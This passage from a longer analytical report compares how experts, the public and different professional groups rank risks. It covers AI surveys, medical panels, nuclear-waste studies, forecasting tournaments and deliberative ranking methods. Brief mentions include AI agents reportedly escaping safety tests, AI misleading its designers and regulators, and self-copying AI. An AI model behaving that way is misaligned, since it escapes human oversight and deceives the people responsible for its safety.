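Thomson and colleagues compared more closely matched groups. They asked 36 experienced helicopter pilots and 28 trainees, all Turkish men with the same military education, to rate 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. The trainees rated five of them significantly higher, including electrical failure, which they rated 49.8 and the pilots 29.6. But the two groups put the incidents in a similar order, with a rank correlation of about 0.82 calculated from their average ratings, so experience mostly lowered the level of worry. The pilots' ratings also matched the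 true frequencies better, perhaps because every pilot receives a detailed report after an accident. Experts on losing control of AI have had much less feedback of this kind.

Rowe and Wright's objection weakens the argument that we should defer to experts because they judge risks more accurately. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the choice of panel matters. Even if an expert panel gives low ratings because most of its members are well-educated men, replacing it with a cross-section of the public will still change the result.

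### Three comparisons on AI

Three recent projects compare the views of experts and the public on AI, using much larger groups. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports both groups' answers to the same questions. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) gave each participant a random 15 of 71 short scenarios about AI in ten years' time. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers several questions from British opinion surveys.

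| | Experts | Public | When they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 1,013 in the United States | 5,410 US adults | Summer and autumn 2024 |
| Brauner and colleagues | 119 academics, most of them in Germany | 1,100 people in Germany | Before August 2025 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 researchers in 92 countries | UK adults, in separate national surveys | Researchers in June and July 2024, public in 2023 |

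None of these samples is ideal. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and only 7.6% responded, so researchers with strong opinions may be overrepresented. They also compared researchers worldwide with the British public, although they found no substantial differences between researchers in Britain and the rest. Brauner and colleagues questioned the academics in English and the public in German.

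All of this evidence is old by AI standards. Pew and O'Donovan et al. finished collecting answers before the Grok scandal and before governments warned that AI agents had escaped safety tests. Either event could have changed how much people worry about AI and which harms worry them.

### Experts worry less

All three projects found that experts are less worried than the public overall. Pew found that 51% of the public and 15% of experts were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and that 43% of the public and 15% of experts thought AI was more likely to harm them than to benefit them. In the British comparison, 87% of researchers and 57% of the public thought the benefits of AI at least matched the risks.

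Rowe and Wright's point about sex applies here too, since women were less enthusiastic than men in both of Pew's groups. Among experts, 53% of men and 30% of women were more excited than concerned. Overall, 47% of experts were, which implies that about three-quarters of them were men. If half had been women, the overall figure would have been about 42%, still far above the public's 11%. Sex therefore explains only a small part of the gap. Education, income and working in AI may explain more.

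In Brauner and colleagues' study, the academics rated the average scenario's risk at 19.3 on a scale from −100 to +100, and the public rated it at 34.7. The question was about risk "for yourself personally", so some of the difference may reflect real differences in the risks the two groups face. A professor of computer science, for example, may have less to fear from software that screens job applicants than a warehouse worker does.

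But some of the public's answers look more like general distrust than estimates of danger. The public gave the scenario in which AI "creates many jobs" a risk rating of 29.0, while the academics gave it −21.3. Members of the public who saw more risk also tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among the academics. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a separate survey in which 41% of AI scientists and 21% of the public saw both high risks and high benefits.

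Experts could also be more positive because they attach less importance to risk. Brauner and colleagues tested this by fitting an equation for each group that predicts how positively a person views AI from the risk and benefit that person sees:

- Academics: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

The academics viewed AI more favourably than the public did because they saw less risk and more benefit in it. Their average overall rating was −4.0, compared with −19.7 for the public. The two groups also weighed risk and benefit differently. Benefit counts about 3.2 times as much as risk for the academics and about twice as much for the public, and Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts discount risk more heavily. But the different weights explain almost none of the gap in overall ratings. Putting the public's average ratings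 for risk (34.7) and benefit (−5.2) into the academics' equation gives −20.1, almost the same as the public's actual average.

That makes the disagreement look more factual than the one over nuclear power, where the groups described the technology similarly but counted different things. It may still depend partly on values, because usefulness is not purely a matter of fact.

### Agreement at the top of the list

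The groups agree more about which harms are worst. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked how AI could make people's lives worse, researchers and the British public had the same top three answers: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social interaction.

In the German study, both groups rated the misuse of AI by criminals as the highest risk and AI that determines warfare as the third highest. The only other scenarios in both groups' top six were AI that supervises people's private lives and AI that knows everything about them.

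Further down, the groups part over some scenarios and almost coincide on others:

| Scenario | Risk, academics | Risk, public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps us to have better relationships | −31.4 | 32.5 | 63.9 |
| Explains its decisions | −50.8 | 11.3 | 62.1 |
| Creates many jobs | −21.3 | 29.0 | 50.3 |
| Flies and lands aircraft by itself | −13.0 | 37.0 | 50.0 |
| Administers justice | 39.5 | 64.6 | 25.1 |
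| Destroys many jobs | 46.4 | 48.7 | 2.3 |
| Decides on hiring, promotion and dismissal | 56.3 | 58.0 | 1.7 |
| Threatens my private future | 14.0 | 14.2 | 0.2 |
| Prefers certain groups of people | 62.3 | 38.2 | −24.1 |

AI judges rank 4th for risk among the public and 21st among the academics, while AI that favours certain groups ranks joint 35th among the public and 7th among the academics. The academics weren't less concerned than the public about every harm, as they gave higher risk ratings to 17 of the 71 scenarios.

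These positions are approximate because only about 25 academics saw each scenario (119 × 15/71). Because their answers varied widely, the margin of error for each scenario is roughly 25 points either way. The gaps of 50 points or more are too large to dismiss as chance, but the gap on AI judges might be much smaller in a bigger sample.

The ratings are also a poor guide to severity. Both groups rated AI that destroys humanity as less risky than AI that makes hiring decisions. Presumably they rated it lower because they thought it unlikely, though the public thought it much more likely than the academics did. A panel that banned things in order of these ratings would ban hiring software before anything that might cause human extinction.

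Pew asked how many people were extremely or very concerned about particular harms:

| Harm | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |
| Job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |

The public was about equally worried about bias, job losses and loss of human connection, while experts were more than twice as likely to be highly worried about bias as about jobs. If a panel listed every harm that most of its members were highly worried about, inaccurate information and bias would be on the list whatever the mix of experts and public. Job losses would drop off once experts made up more than about 19% of the panel (6/31), and loss of human connection once they made up more than 35% (7/20).

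The near-zero gap over job losses in Germany seems to contradict Pew's 31-point gap. One possible explanation is that the German academics also saw an upside. They gave the destruction of many jobs a benefit rating of 13.0, while the public gave it −13.6. Someone who considers job losses risky but useful might well tell Pew that they aren't very concerned.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked the researchers an open question about which one thing worried them most about AI. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). Only 3% named existential risk, such as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention the media and policymakers give existential risk.

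The 3% figure shows that worries about extinction weren't typical of AI researchers in mid-2024. But the team sorted the answers into about 50 categories and counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4%. Combining existential risk with alignment and control, advanced AI, and human disempowerment would give at most about 10%, while combining malicious use with misuse would give up to 20%. The figure also covers only each researcher's chief worry, so it leaves out anyone who would have ranked extinction second. The public didn't answer the same open question, so the 3% can't show whether researchers and the public disagree about extinction.

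### Little evidence about bans

There is good evidence on how worried experts and the public are and fairly good evidence on how they rank harms, but hardly any on how willing they are to ban them. In their 1978 study, Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 League members about acceptable risk. The members generally thought existing risks were too high, but the study included no experts for comparison. The EPA's staff ranked problems rather than remedies.

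In Pew's surveys, both experts and the public were more likely to worry that the US government would do too little to regulate AI than too much, but majorities of both had little or no confidence that it could regulate AI effectively. As with the British polls, support for regulation doesn't show which uses people would forbid.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers cared less than the British public about having AI explain its decisions. The public might therefore accept a wider ban on unexplained systems, though most of the British jurors chose an unexplained one for medical uses.

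The most comparable question was whether AI companies should be allowed to train their models on text and images without the creators' explicit permission. Among researchers, 47% of those in universities and 43% of those in industry said no. In a 2023 survey of the British public, 37% said no, but 25% didn't know, compared with 5% of the researchers. Of those with an opinion, roughly half in each group would forbid it, even though the researchers were much more positive about AI than the public.

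## Do different kinds of experts rank harms differently?

An average of experts' views can hide disagreements among them, just as an average of the public's views can. Physicists and biologists can both claim to be experts on nuclear waste, and an organiser who invites only physicists may determine the panel's answer by doing so. The clearest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have asked panels with different members the same questions.

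### How doctors rate an operation

In the 1980s, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a method for judging treatments when clinical trials give no clear answer. Researchers using it sort patients by symptoms, medical history and test results into detailed scenarios called indications. One operation may have hundreds or thousands of them. The panel members, often nine doctors, read a review of the evidence and rate each indication from 1 (harms greatly outweigh benefits) to 9 (benefits greatly outweigh harms), ignoring cost. They first rate alone, then meet to discuss their differences and rate again in private.

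A median panel rating of 7 or more makes the treatment appropriate for that kind of patient, 3 or less makes it inappropriate, and anything in between makes it uncertain. The treatment also counts as uncertain if the panelists disagree too much. Because the panelists weigh harms against benefits, their ratings are closer to a decision about a ban than the severity ratings in the Delphi study of AI risks are.

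The median of nine ratings is the fifth highest, so five members who give the same rating determine the median, whatever the other four choose. On one American panel that rated heart procedures, six members performed at least one of those procedures themselves.

### Surgeons on surgery

In 1992 Lucian Leape and colleagues compared a panel of surgeons with a mixed panel on carotid endarterectomy, an operation that clears an artery in the neck to prevent strokes. The surgeons rated it more favourably. *Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels* (Coulter, 1995) reports a similar result for spinal manipulation, a treatment for back pain. One nine-member panel consisted entirely of chiropractors, who practise this treatment, and the other mixed chiropractors with medical doctors. Both panels called manipulation inappropriate more often than appropriate,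 but the chiropractors called it appropriate more often than the mixed panel did.

James Kahan and colleagues at RAND found the same tendency across several procedures in 1996. *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* (Herrin and colleagues, 1997) measured its size within a single panel on surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysms, dangerous bulges in the body's main artery. Across 782 indications, vascular surgeons gave an average rating of 5.1 and the other doctors 4.5. The gap was wider when the panel rated whether surgery was necessary, meaning that it would be wrong not to offer it. The surgeons averaged 6.8 and the other doctors 5.8. Surgery usually needs a median of 7 to count as necessary, so the surgeons' average was just below the threshold and the other doctors' was more than a point below it. The panel's combined ratings alone would not have shown that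 the specialties disagreed.

*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covers 22 studies that compared individuals within panels and 30 that compared whole panels. Doctors who perform a procedure tended to rate it more favourably than doctors who don't. Apart from specialty, the review found little general evidence that members' characteristics matter, and no clear pattern by country. It also found that people who have to meet performance criteria are more critical of them than others are. AI companies are in the same position when they comment on proposed limits for AI.

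A comparison of two panels can seem more conclusive than it is. Coulter's two panels had 18 members in total, so a couple of unusually strict doctors could account for some of the gap, no matter how many indications each member rated. Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, point out that many earlier studies treated each rating as independent, which made their results seem more certain than they were.

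Their own experiment avoided this problem and was much larger. They recruited 346 English clinicians into 20 groups to rate four treatments for chronic fatigue, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic back pain. Half the groups contained only general practitioners (GPs), and the rest also included mental health professionals. Profession made more difference than age or sex. For chronic fatigue, mental health professionals rated cognitive behavioural therapy about 1.2 points higher on a nine-point scale than GPs did. GPs were slightly keener on both antidepressants, which they often prescribe, and a brief form of psychodynamic therapy, which few of them provide. Clinicians' preference for treatments they provide themselves therefore explains only part of the pattern.

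The experiment also suggests that the professions didn't differ simply because the GPs were unaware of the evidence. Twelve of the groups received a review of the research and eight did not. If unawareness were the cause, the review should have narrowed the gap between GPs and mental health professionals, but it had no detectable effect on it. Discussion didn't close the gap over cognitive behavioural therapy either, because the mental health professionals raised their ratings slightly more between rounds than the GPs did.

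### Where a doctor works

Doctors with similar training can also disagree because of their workplace. Ayanian, Landrum and Normand (1998) asked 1,058 doctors in five American states about using coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, after a heart attack. For uncomplicated cases, cardiologists who performed invasive procedures rated angiography more highly than those who didn't. Doctors at hospitals that offered bypass surgery and angioplasty, a way of widening blocked arteries, also gave it higher ratings. Doctors who worked for health maintenance organisations gave it lower ratings. These organisations typically receive a fixed payment for each member, so an extra procedure costs them money.

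Self-interest would explain all three results, but so would other factors. For example, a picture of a blocked artery is more useful in a hospital that can unblock it. Doctors in New York also gave lower ratings, although they had no obvious financial reason to.

The same study suggests that a small, well-chosen panel can reflect the views of a much larger group, even when specialties disagree, as they did here. Nine clinical experts rated the same 20 indications as the thousand practising doctors surveyed, and the panel's median was within one point of the doctors' median for 17 of the indications.

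### Physicists and biologists on nuclear waste

*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about environmental risks, particularly nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and wanted stricter environmental management. They also strongly opposed imposing risks on people who hadn't consented.

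That opposition reflects a value judgment, since no fact about waste can show whether consent is required. But life scientists also know more about what radiation does to cells, while physicists and engineers know more about containing it, so each group may have worried about the part of the problem it understood best.

Scientists' views also differed by employer, whatever their field. Those at universities and in state or local government saw greater nuclear risks than those who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants. Training is a harder way to explain this gap, because a university physicist and a physicist at a private laboratory have much the same education. But scientists choose their jobs, and someone who distrusts nuclear power is unlikely to apply to a company that promotes it.

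### What is true and what to allow

A later study, *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006), asked scientists separate questions about the facts and the rules, which few surveys do. It concerned a long dispute over how many cancers small doses of radiation cause. Some scientists think that doses below a threshold do little harm. Others think that harm is proportional to the dose, even at the lowest doses. A third view is that small doses are disproportionately dangerous. American spending on nuclear waste and contaminated sites could differ by more than a trillion dollars depending on which view regulators adopt.

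When the US National Academy of Sciences appointed a committee to review the evidence, critics of nuclear power complained that the Academy had stacked the nominees with people who wanted looser standards. The membership changed modestly, and in 2005 the committee concluded that the evidence for proportional harm had become stronger.

Barke and colleagues surveyed staff at four national laboratories and members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that has often criticised nuclear programmes. They analysed the answers of those with a master's degree or doctorate:

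| | National laboratories | Union of Concerned Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 872 | 865 |
| Think a threshold is most likely | 70.2% | 47.7% |
| Would base safety standards on proportional harm | 43.2% | 36.2% |
| Would base standards on extra danger at low doses | Not the most common choice | 35.7% |
| Chose a more cautious model for standards than the one they believed | 53.1% | 50.2% |

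The two groups disagreed about the science, but about half of each favored rules more cautious than their own view of the science implied. Fewer than 1% in either group favored rules less cautious than their view implied. Much of their disagreement over standards therefore seems to come from different beliefs about radiation rather than from one group being more cautious by temperament.

Values still influenced who added the margin. Scientists with egalitarian views, and those who objected to imposing risks on others, were more likely to jump from a threshold to the most cautious model, while those who wanted experts to make technical decisions were less likely to. Being liberal or conservative made no detectable difference. Together, the measured characteristics explained only about 17% of the variation in scientists' caution. Values may also have affected what the scientists believed about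 radiation. Slovic argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that worldviews influence scientists' judgements of risk as they do the public's, particularly when scientists work at the limits of their expertise.

### The white male effect

In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz published a survey in which about 1,500 Americans rated the health risks of 25 hazards. White men gave consistently lower ratings than white women or non-white people of either sex. The gap came largely from about 30% of the white men, who rated the risks extremely low. These men tended to be better educated, richer and more conservative than other people, and they trusted institutions and authorities more.

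Biology is a poor explanation for why white men see less risk, because non-white men didn't share the pattern. Flynn and his colleagues suggested that white men may see less risk in technology because they do more to create and manage it and benefit more from it. In 2007 Dan Kahan and others traced the effect mainly to white men who favour hierarchy and individual freedom from interference. They argued that these men dismiss a danger when taking it seriously would threaten activities their status depends on. In a 2011 Swedish study, Anna Olofsson and Saman Rashid found no real difference between men and women, which they attributed to Sweden's relative equality between the sexes. People with a foreign background did see more risk.

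Scientific training doesn't seem to remove these differences, since Barke and colleagues note that research on scientists has found patterns like those in the general public. That matters for AI panels because they are mostly male. But in Barke and colleagues' own survey about radiation, sex had no detectable effect on the jump to the most cautious model once they accounted for values. If the same holds for AI, adding women to a panel whose members share an outlook may change the result less than adding people with a different outlook.

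### Companies and limits on AI

Evidence about different kinds of AI expert is thinner. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts in September and October 2024 how to set thresholds, the points at which an AI system needs extra safeguards. Most of the 379 people they invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers outside it. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

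These are the largest differences between people in the private sector and everyone else. The last column gives the private-sector share at which a panel's average rating would fall to zero:

| Statement | Private sector | Others | Share for zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the computing power spent on training to pick out systems for further scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 | 83% |
| Set separate thresholds for open models, which anyone can download | −0.42 | 0.52 | 55% |
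| Notify an independent public body if a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 | Never |
| Weak tests make capability thresholds hard to set | 0.67 | 1.46 | Never |
| Base capability thresholds on what level of risk is unacceptable | −0.08 | 0.70 | 89% |

A panel would oppose four of these statements only if an overwhelming majority of its members came from the private sector, if at all. The exception is the statement on separate thresholds for open models. Industry made up 47% of respondents when the European Commission consulted on its AI bans, and a panel with that share would give separate thresholds an average rating of about 0.08, which is practically neutral.

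Only about 25 of the people who finished the survey worked in the private sector. All five of their averages are multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that the calculation may have included as few as 12 of them. With 98 statements, chance alone would also produce about five gaps that look statistically significant. The gaps in this comparison are probably too large to be due to chance, but their exact size is uncertain.

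The private-sector respondents resisted rules that would cost companies money or bring in an outside authority. This fits the finding that people dislike the criteria they have to meet, although not everyone in the private sector works for an AI developer. Some of their resistance may also have come from technical knowledge. Experts of all kinds agreed that computing power alone can't show whether a system's risk is unacceptable, and someone who trains models for a living may know more ways to get around a threshold based on it.

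Experts with different stakes in an issue don't always disagree about it. In the worldwide survey of AI researchers, those in industry were almost as likely as those at universities to oppose training on people's work without explicit permission, though companies have far more to lose from a rule requiring permission.

### Whose views should count

The same experts firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and were mildly against leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). They also rated whose input should count:

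| Source of input | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
| AI companies | 1.12 |
| People most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| The public | 0.66 |

Every group had support, but the two ranked lowest were also the two that the survey hadn't set out to recruit. Some respondents warned that the public, including those most affected, often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. In the Ipsos survey on GM food, by contrast, the British public ranked itself slightly ahead of university scientists. Only about a quarter of the AI experts were academics, so most of those who put academics first weren't voting for their own profession. A preference for people like themselves therefore doesn't fully explain the rankings.

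Schuett and colleagues also ran a consultation that anyone could join. Only 45 people took part, at least three of whom had also taken the expert survey, so it is weak evidence on whether the public would have rated itself higher.

### Specialists and forecasters

Different kinds of experts disagree more about the chance of catastrophe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a tournament that brought together specialists in various dangers and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants debated for months, with prizes for persuading one another, but barely changed their estimates.

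The choice of group affects how others cite the tournament. Saeri and colleagues write that its forecasters estimated roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI, which is the specialists' figure.

In 2023 the institute ran a smaller experiment with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading and arguing. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap means little. But if one side had simply missed something, sharing information for that long ought to have changed the estimates more.

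By 2025 the institute could check some of the tournament's short-term predictions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters had done so by more. They had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists had given it 8.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across all the tournament's subjects, however, neither group was clearly more accurate, and people's accuracy on short-term questions was only weakly related to how likely they thought extinction was.

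These results weaken the case for preferring superforecasters' estimates of AI risk because of their track record, which is mostly on political and economic questions. But the results don't establish that the specialists are right about extinction, because someone can correctly expect AI to become capable quickly and still misjudge whether it will escape control. The specialists may also have entered the field partly because they feared a catastrophe.

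### Two lists of things to forbid

Human rights organisations and AI safety scientists both call for red lines, but on different harms. Global Partners' *Drawing the Line* (2026) calls for bans on social scoring, predictive policing, biometric mass surveillance, and AI built to manipulate people or exploit the vulnerable. It doesn't mention bioweapons or AI that copies itself, which are on the Beijing scientists' list.

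The two groups' concerns come closest to overlapping on deception, but the victims differ. The Beijing scientists want to stop AI from misleading its designers and regulators about how dangerous it is, while Global Partners wants to protect ordinary users from manipulation. In most of Global Partners' examples, a government or company uses AI against people and the software works as intended. Most of the scientists' examples involve an AI system that acts without permission or gives somebody a dangerous ability.

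The two sides also mean different things by a red line. Schuett and colleagues, who cite the Beijing list, define one as a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Predictive policing doesn't fit that definition, because police forces can do it with fairly ordinary statistics. Global Partners reserves the term for harms inherent in a system's purpose, where "no safeguard is sufficient". AI that can help with weapons design might not fit that definition, because the same model could also design medicines. So when experts in the threshold survey agreed that a company should shut down a system that crosses a red line (1.07), they were not endorsing the rights group's bans.

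Global Partners argues that its red lines only apply existing human rights law, which already restricts practices that nobody can show to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. This argument is strong against surveillance of whole populations but weaker against predictive policing. People disagree about whether some uses of predictive policing are proportionate, and the answer depends partly on how accurate the software is and how much crime it prevents.

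Neither list is evidence that its supporters would reject the other, since Global Partners exists to defend human rights and the Beijing meeting was about catastrophe. Global Partners asks the UN's scientific panel on AI to gather evidence on high-risk capabilities as well as uses. The Beijing scientists do not represent their whole field, since only 3% of AI researchers in the worldwide survey named existential risk as their main worry.

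### Telling the explanations apart

A researcher could give the rights lawyers and safety scientists the same dozen proposals and ask three questions about each harm: how likely it is, how bad it would be, and whether to forbid its cause. If the two groups gave similar answers to the first two questions but different answers to the third, they would be disagreeing mainly about values. If they differed about likelihood, the next step would be to share evidence and ask again, as the medical experiment and the forecasting tournament did. Any remaining disagreement wouldn't necessarily be about values, because people also interpret the same evidence differently.

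It is harder to find out whether a field changes people or attracts those who already think a certain way. Biologists may worry about radiation because of their training, or they may have chosen biology out of a concern for living things that also makes them wary of radiation. A survey of qualified biologists can't distinguish between these explanations, but researchers could do so by questioning students before they choose a field and again after they qualify. If future biologists were already more worried than their peers at 18, training would explain less of the gap.

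The same method works for employers, and it suits AI well because researchers often move between universities, companies and government institutes. Suppose a researcher becomes more sceptical of computing thresholds within a year of joining an AI company. Selection can't easily explain the change, but the researcher may have learned something about how models work or may have started to share the company's interests. Researchers who leave could help distinguish these explanations, because they keep most of what they learned but lose the salary. If their scepticism lasts, knowledge is the more likely cause, though any shares they kept would still give them a financial interest in the company.

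## How much is due to the procedure rather than the people?

In the medical experiment on therapies, general practitioners and mental health professionals still disagreed after reading and discussing the same research. Another series of experiments, which began at Carnegie Mellon University, had more encouraging results. The team, which included Baruch Fischhoff, one of the psychologists who had compared experts with lay people in 1978, designed a procedure for ranking very different risks. Risk managers, American lay people and residents of a Chinese city all moved towards agreement when they used it. These experiments are the strongest evidence that a panel's result may depend more on how organisers run it than on who sits on it.

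### The dangers of an imaginary school

Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, complained that most earlier ranking exercises had described each risk in different terms, and that nobody had checked whether another group would get the same result. They invented a middle school with 22 risks to its pupils and developed a procedure for ranking them:

1. The organisers decide which risks to compare and which attributes to describe them by, such as deaths per year, injuries, and how well scientists understand the risk.
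2. Experts estimate each attribute and write a short summary sheet on each risk, always in the same layout.
3. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the risks alone.
4. Each participant ranks the attributes by importance. The organisers calculate what order of risks those priorities imply, and the participant looks at where it differs from the first ranking and may revise.
5. A small group discusses the risks and agrees on a joint ranking.
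6. Each participant ranks the risks once more in private and is free to depart from the group.

*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) tested the procedure on 218 risk managers. *Ecological Risk Ranking* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2004) had 23 lay people rank ten hazards in an imaginary Midwestern county. *Prioritizing Environmental Health Risks in the UAE* (Willis, MacDonald Gibson and colleagues, 2010) used the procedure for a real government plan, and *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) describes a trial in China. Twenty-six members of the American public used it in 2012 to rank ten threats to the United States, including hurricanes and terrorist attacks.

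The table shows how closely participants agreed at the start and at the end, measured as the correlation between two people's rankings, averaged over all pairs. A value of 1 means everyone gave the same order, and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. Ranges span the values for the separate groups.

| Setting | Participants | First rankings | Final rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary school | 218 risk managers | 0.59 | 0.86 |
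| Imaginary county | 23 lay people | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| United Arab Emirates | 73 stakeholders in five groups | 0.17 to 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.93 |
| Chinese city | Five groups of 8 or 9 people | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Threats to the United States | 26 lay people in three groups | 0.15 to 0.44 | 0.54 to 0.77 |

Some of this convergence may be deference. In the school experiment, the group's ranking predicted a member's final ranking about twice as strongly as the member's own first ranking did, and among the 23 lay people, about five times as strongly. This pattern would appear whether members had learned from the discussion or simply given in.

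Comparing separate groups is more informative, because groups that never meet can't put pressure on one another. Morgan and colleagues found that different groups of risk managers produced similar rankings, though they didn't always agree on which attributes mattered most. In the Emirates, all five groups placed air pollution among the highest risks and contaminated soil and groundwater among the lowest. The results shaped a national strategic plan. For that plan, *Environmental Risks to Public Health in the United Arab Emirates* (MacDonald Gibson and Farah, 2012) set out to estimate the illnesses and early deaths caused by 14 types of pollution.

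### Same people, different question

None of these figures directly measures the effect of who takes part. The 218 risk managers and the 23 lay people ranked different hazards, so differences between their rankings could come from the hazards as well as the people. The Chinese trial comes closest. Its researchers thought the method might work differently in China because of greater deference to technical expertise or scepticism about public participation. They found hints of cultural differences but no substantial effect on how well the method worked. That is reassuring about the procedure, but it doesn't show that Chinese and American groups would rank the same hazards in the same order.

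There is better evidence that a change of procedure can narrow the gap between experts and the public. In one study, 2,065 survey participants judged 12 environmental risks one at a time, and their assessments differed from an earlier expert assessment. When they ranked the risks together, their order was similar to the experts'. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the public and the experts had different priorities.

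The exercise on threats to the United States supports the same conclusion. Its lay participants' final ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with expected deaths, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups in the 1978 study and 0.92 for that study's experts. The hazards and measures differ, so this is only a rough comparison. But it suggests that lay people who see death estimates rank risks more as experts do, even when the sheets also describe other features, such as how much control people have over a risk.

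### What the organisers settle first

A group that starts from the same sheets has already accepted many decisions, including which attributes to include. Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005), in *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*, explain that the team chose some attributes to reflect earlier research on how lay people perceive risk. To extend the method to the natural environment, they collected 39 attributes and had 125 lay people use them to rate 83 hazards. Lay concerns were therefore on the sheets before any panel met. If engineers alone had written the sheets, even a panel of lay people might have talked mostly about deaths and costs.

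Organisers also decide how to divide up the risks. Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000), in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking*, warn that defining the categories involves value choices that can have important effects on the ranking. Suppose AI-enabled fraud costs a country $100 million a year and biased hiring software costs it $50 million. Fraud ranks first by cost, but if the organisers split it into voice cloning ($40 million), fake shops ($35 million) and romance scams ($25 million), biased hiring ranks first, even though the total harm is the same. Konisky, in *Comparative Risk Projects*, found that such differences in design make it harder to compare the rankings that American public agencies have produced.

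In the exercise on threats to the United States, the facilitators also reminded participants to think about the whole nation rather than their own exposure. That is sensible for a national plan, but people's own stakes in the result are one of the main reasons to expect different panels to disagree. A claimant wrongly flagged for fraud by software might rank benefit screening much higher without that instruction.

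Even a ranking that everyone accepts lacks information that a ban would require. The US Department of Homeland Security adapted the method to compare cross-border threats as different as terrorism, narcotics and invasive species. Susel, Lasley and colleagues (2016) recognise in *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* that an order alone doesn't show how large each risk is. The first risk on the list could be slightly worse than the second or a thousand times worse, and the last could still be intolerable.

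### When there are no figures to put on the sheet

The procedure worked least well where the experts were unsure. Morgan and colleagues found lower agreement, among both individuals and groups, on a set of high-variance risks. In the American exercise, the three groups ranked pandemic influenza first, second and first, and anthrax attacks ninth, tenth and ninth, but they ranked a terrorist nuclear explosion third, first and sixth. The summary sheet for the nuclear explosion had the widest range of estimates of any hazard. Some participants argued that no terrorist had ever used a nuclear weapon, while others thought it was bound to happen eventually, and they couldn't settle the disagreement using the sheet.

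Many AI harms look more like the nuclear explosion than like influenza. A sheet on losing control of AI would need a figure for expected deaths per year. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. With eight billion people and 78 years, the first estimate gives about 3.1 million expected deaths a year (0.03 × 8 billion / 78) and the second about 390,000. If one panel read only the first figure and another read only the second, the members of each might agree perfectly with one another, but the two panels' rankings would differ. The choice of people would still matter, because the ranking would depend on who wrote the sheet. Printing both figures would be more honest, but it would probably split the panel again, as the nuclear explosion did.

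Biologists who review research for possible misuse have a similar difficulty. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* considers what to do if independent groups could reach radically different conclusions about the same work even after hearing from the researchers. It suggests giving reviewers the crucial considerations from past cases, much as a summary sheet would. It also suggests aligning standards for how much risk to tolerate, which background information cannot do.

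Even agreed figures might not be enough to produce similar rankings of AI risks. The risk managers could disagree about how much each attribute mattered and still rank the risks alike, possibly because a risk that was worse on one attribute was often worse on others. If bus crashes score 8 out of 10 for deaths and 7 for injuries, while food poisoning scores 3 and 4, bus crashes rank first however a panel weighs deaths against injuries.

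The AI harms that people argue over often differ in kind. Suppose help with bioweapons scores 9 for harm to life and 2 for harm to rights, while emotion recognition at work scores 1 and 8. If harm to life has a weight of *w* and harm to rights has a weight of 1 − *w*, the totals are 2 + 7*w* and 8 − 7*w*. They are equal when *w* = 6/14, or about 43%. A panel that gives life more weight than that ranks bioweapons first, and a panel that gives it less ranks emotion recognition first, even though both agree on every score.

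### Four ways to count the same ratings

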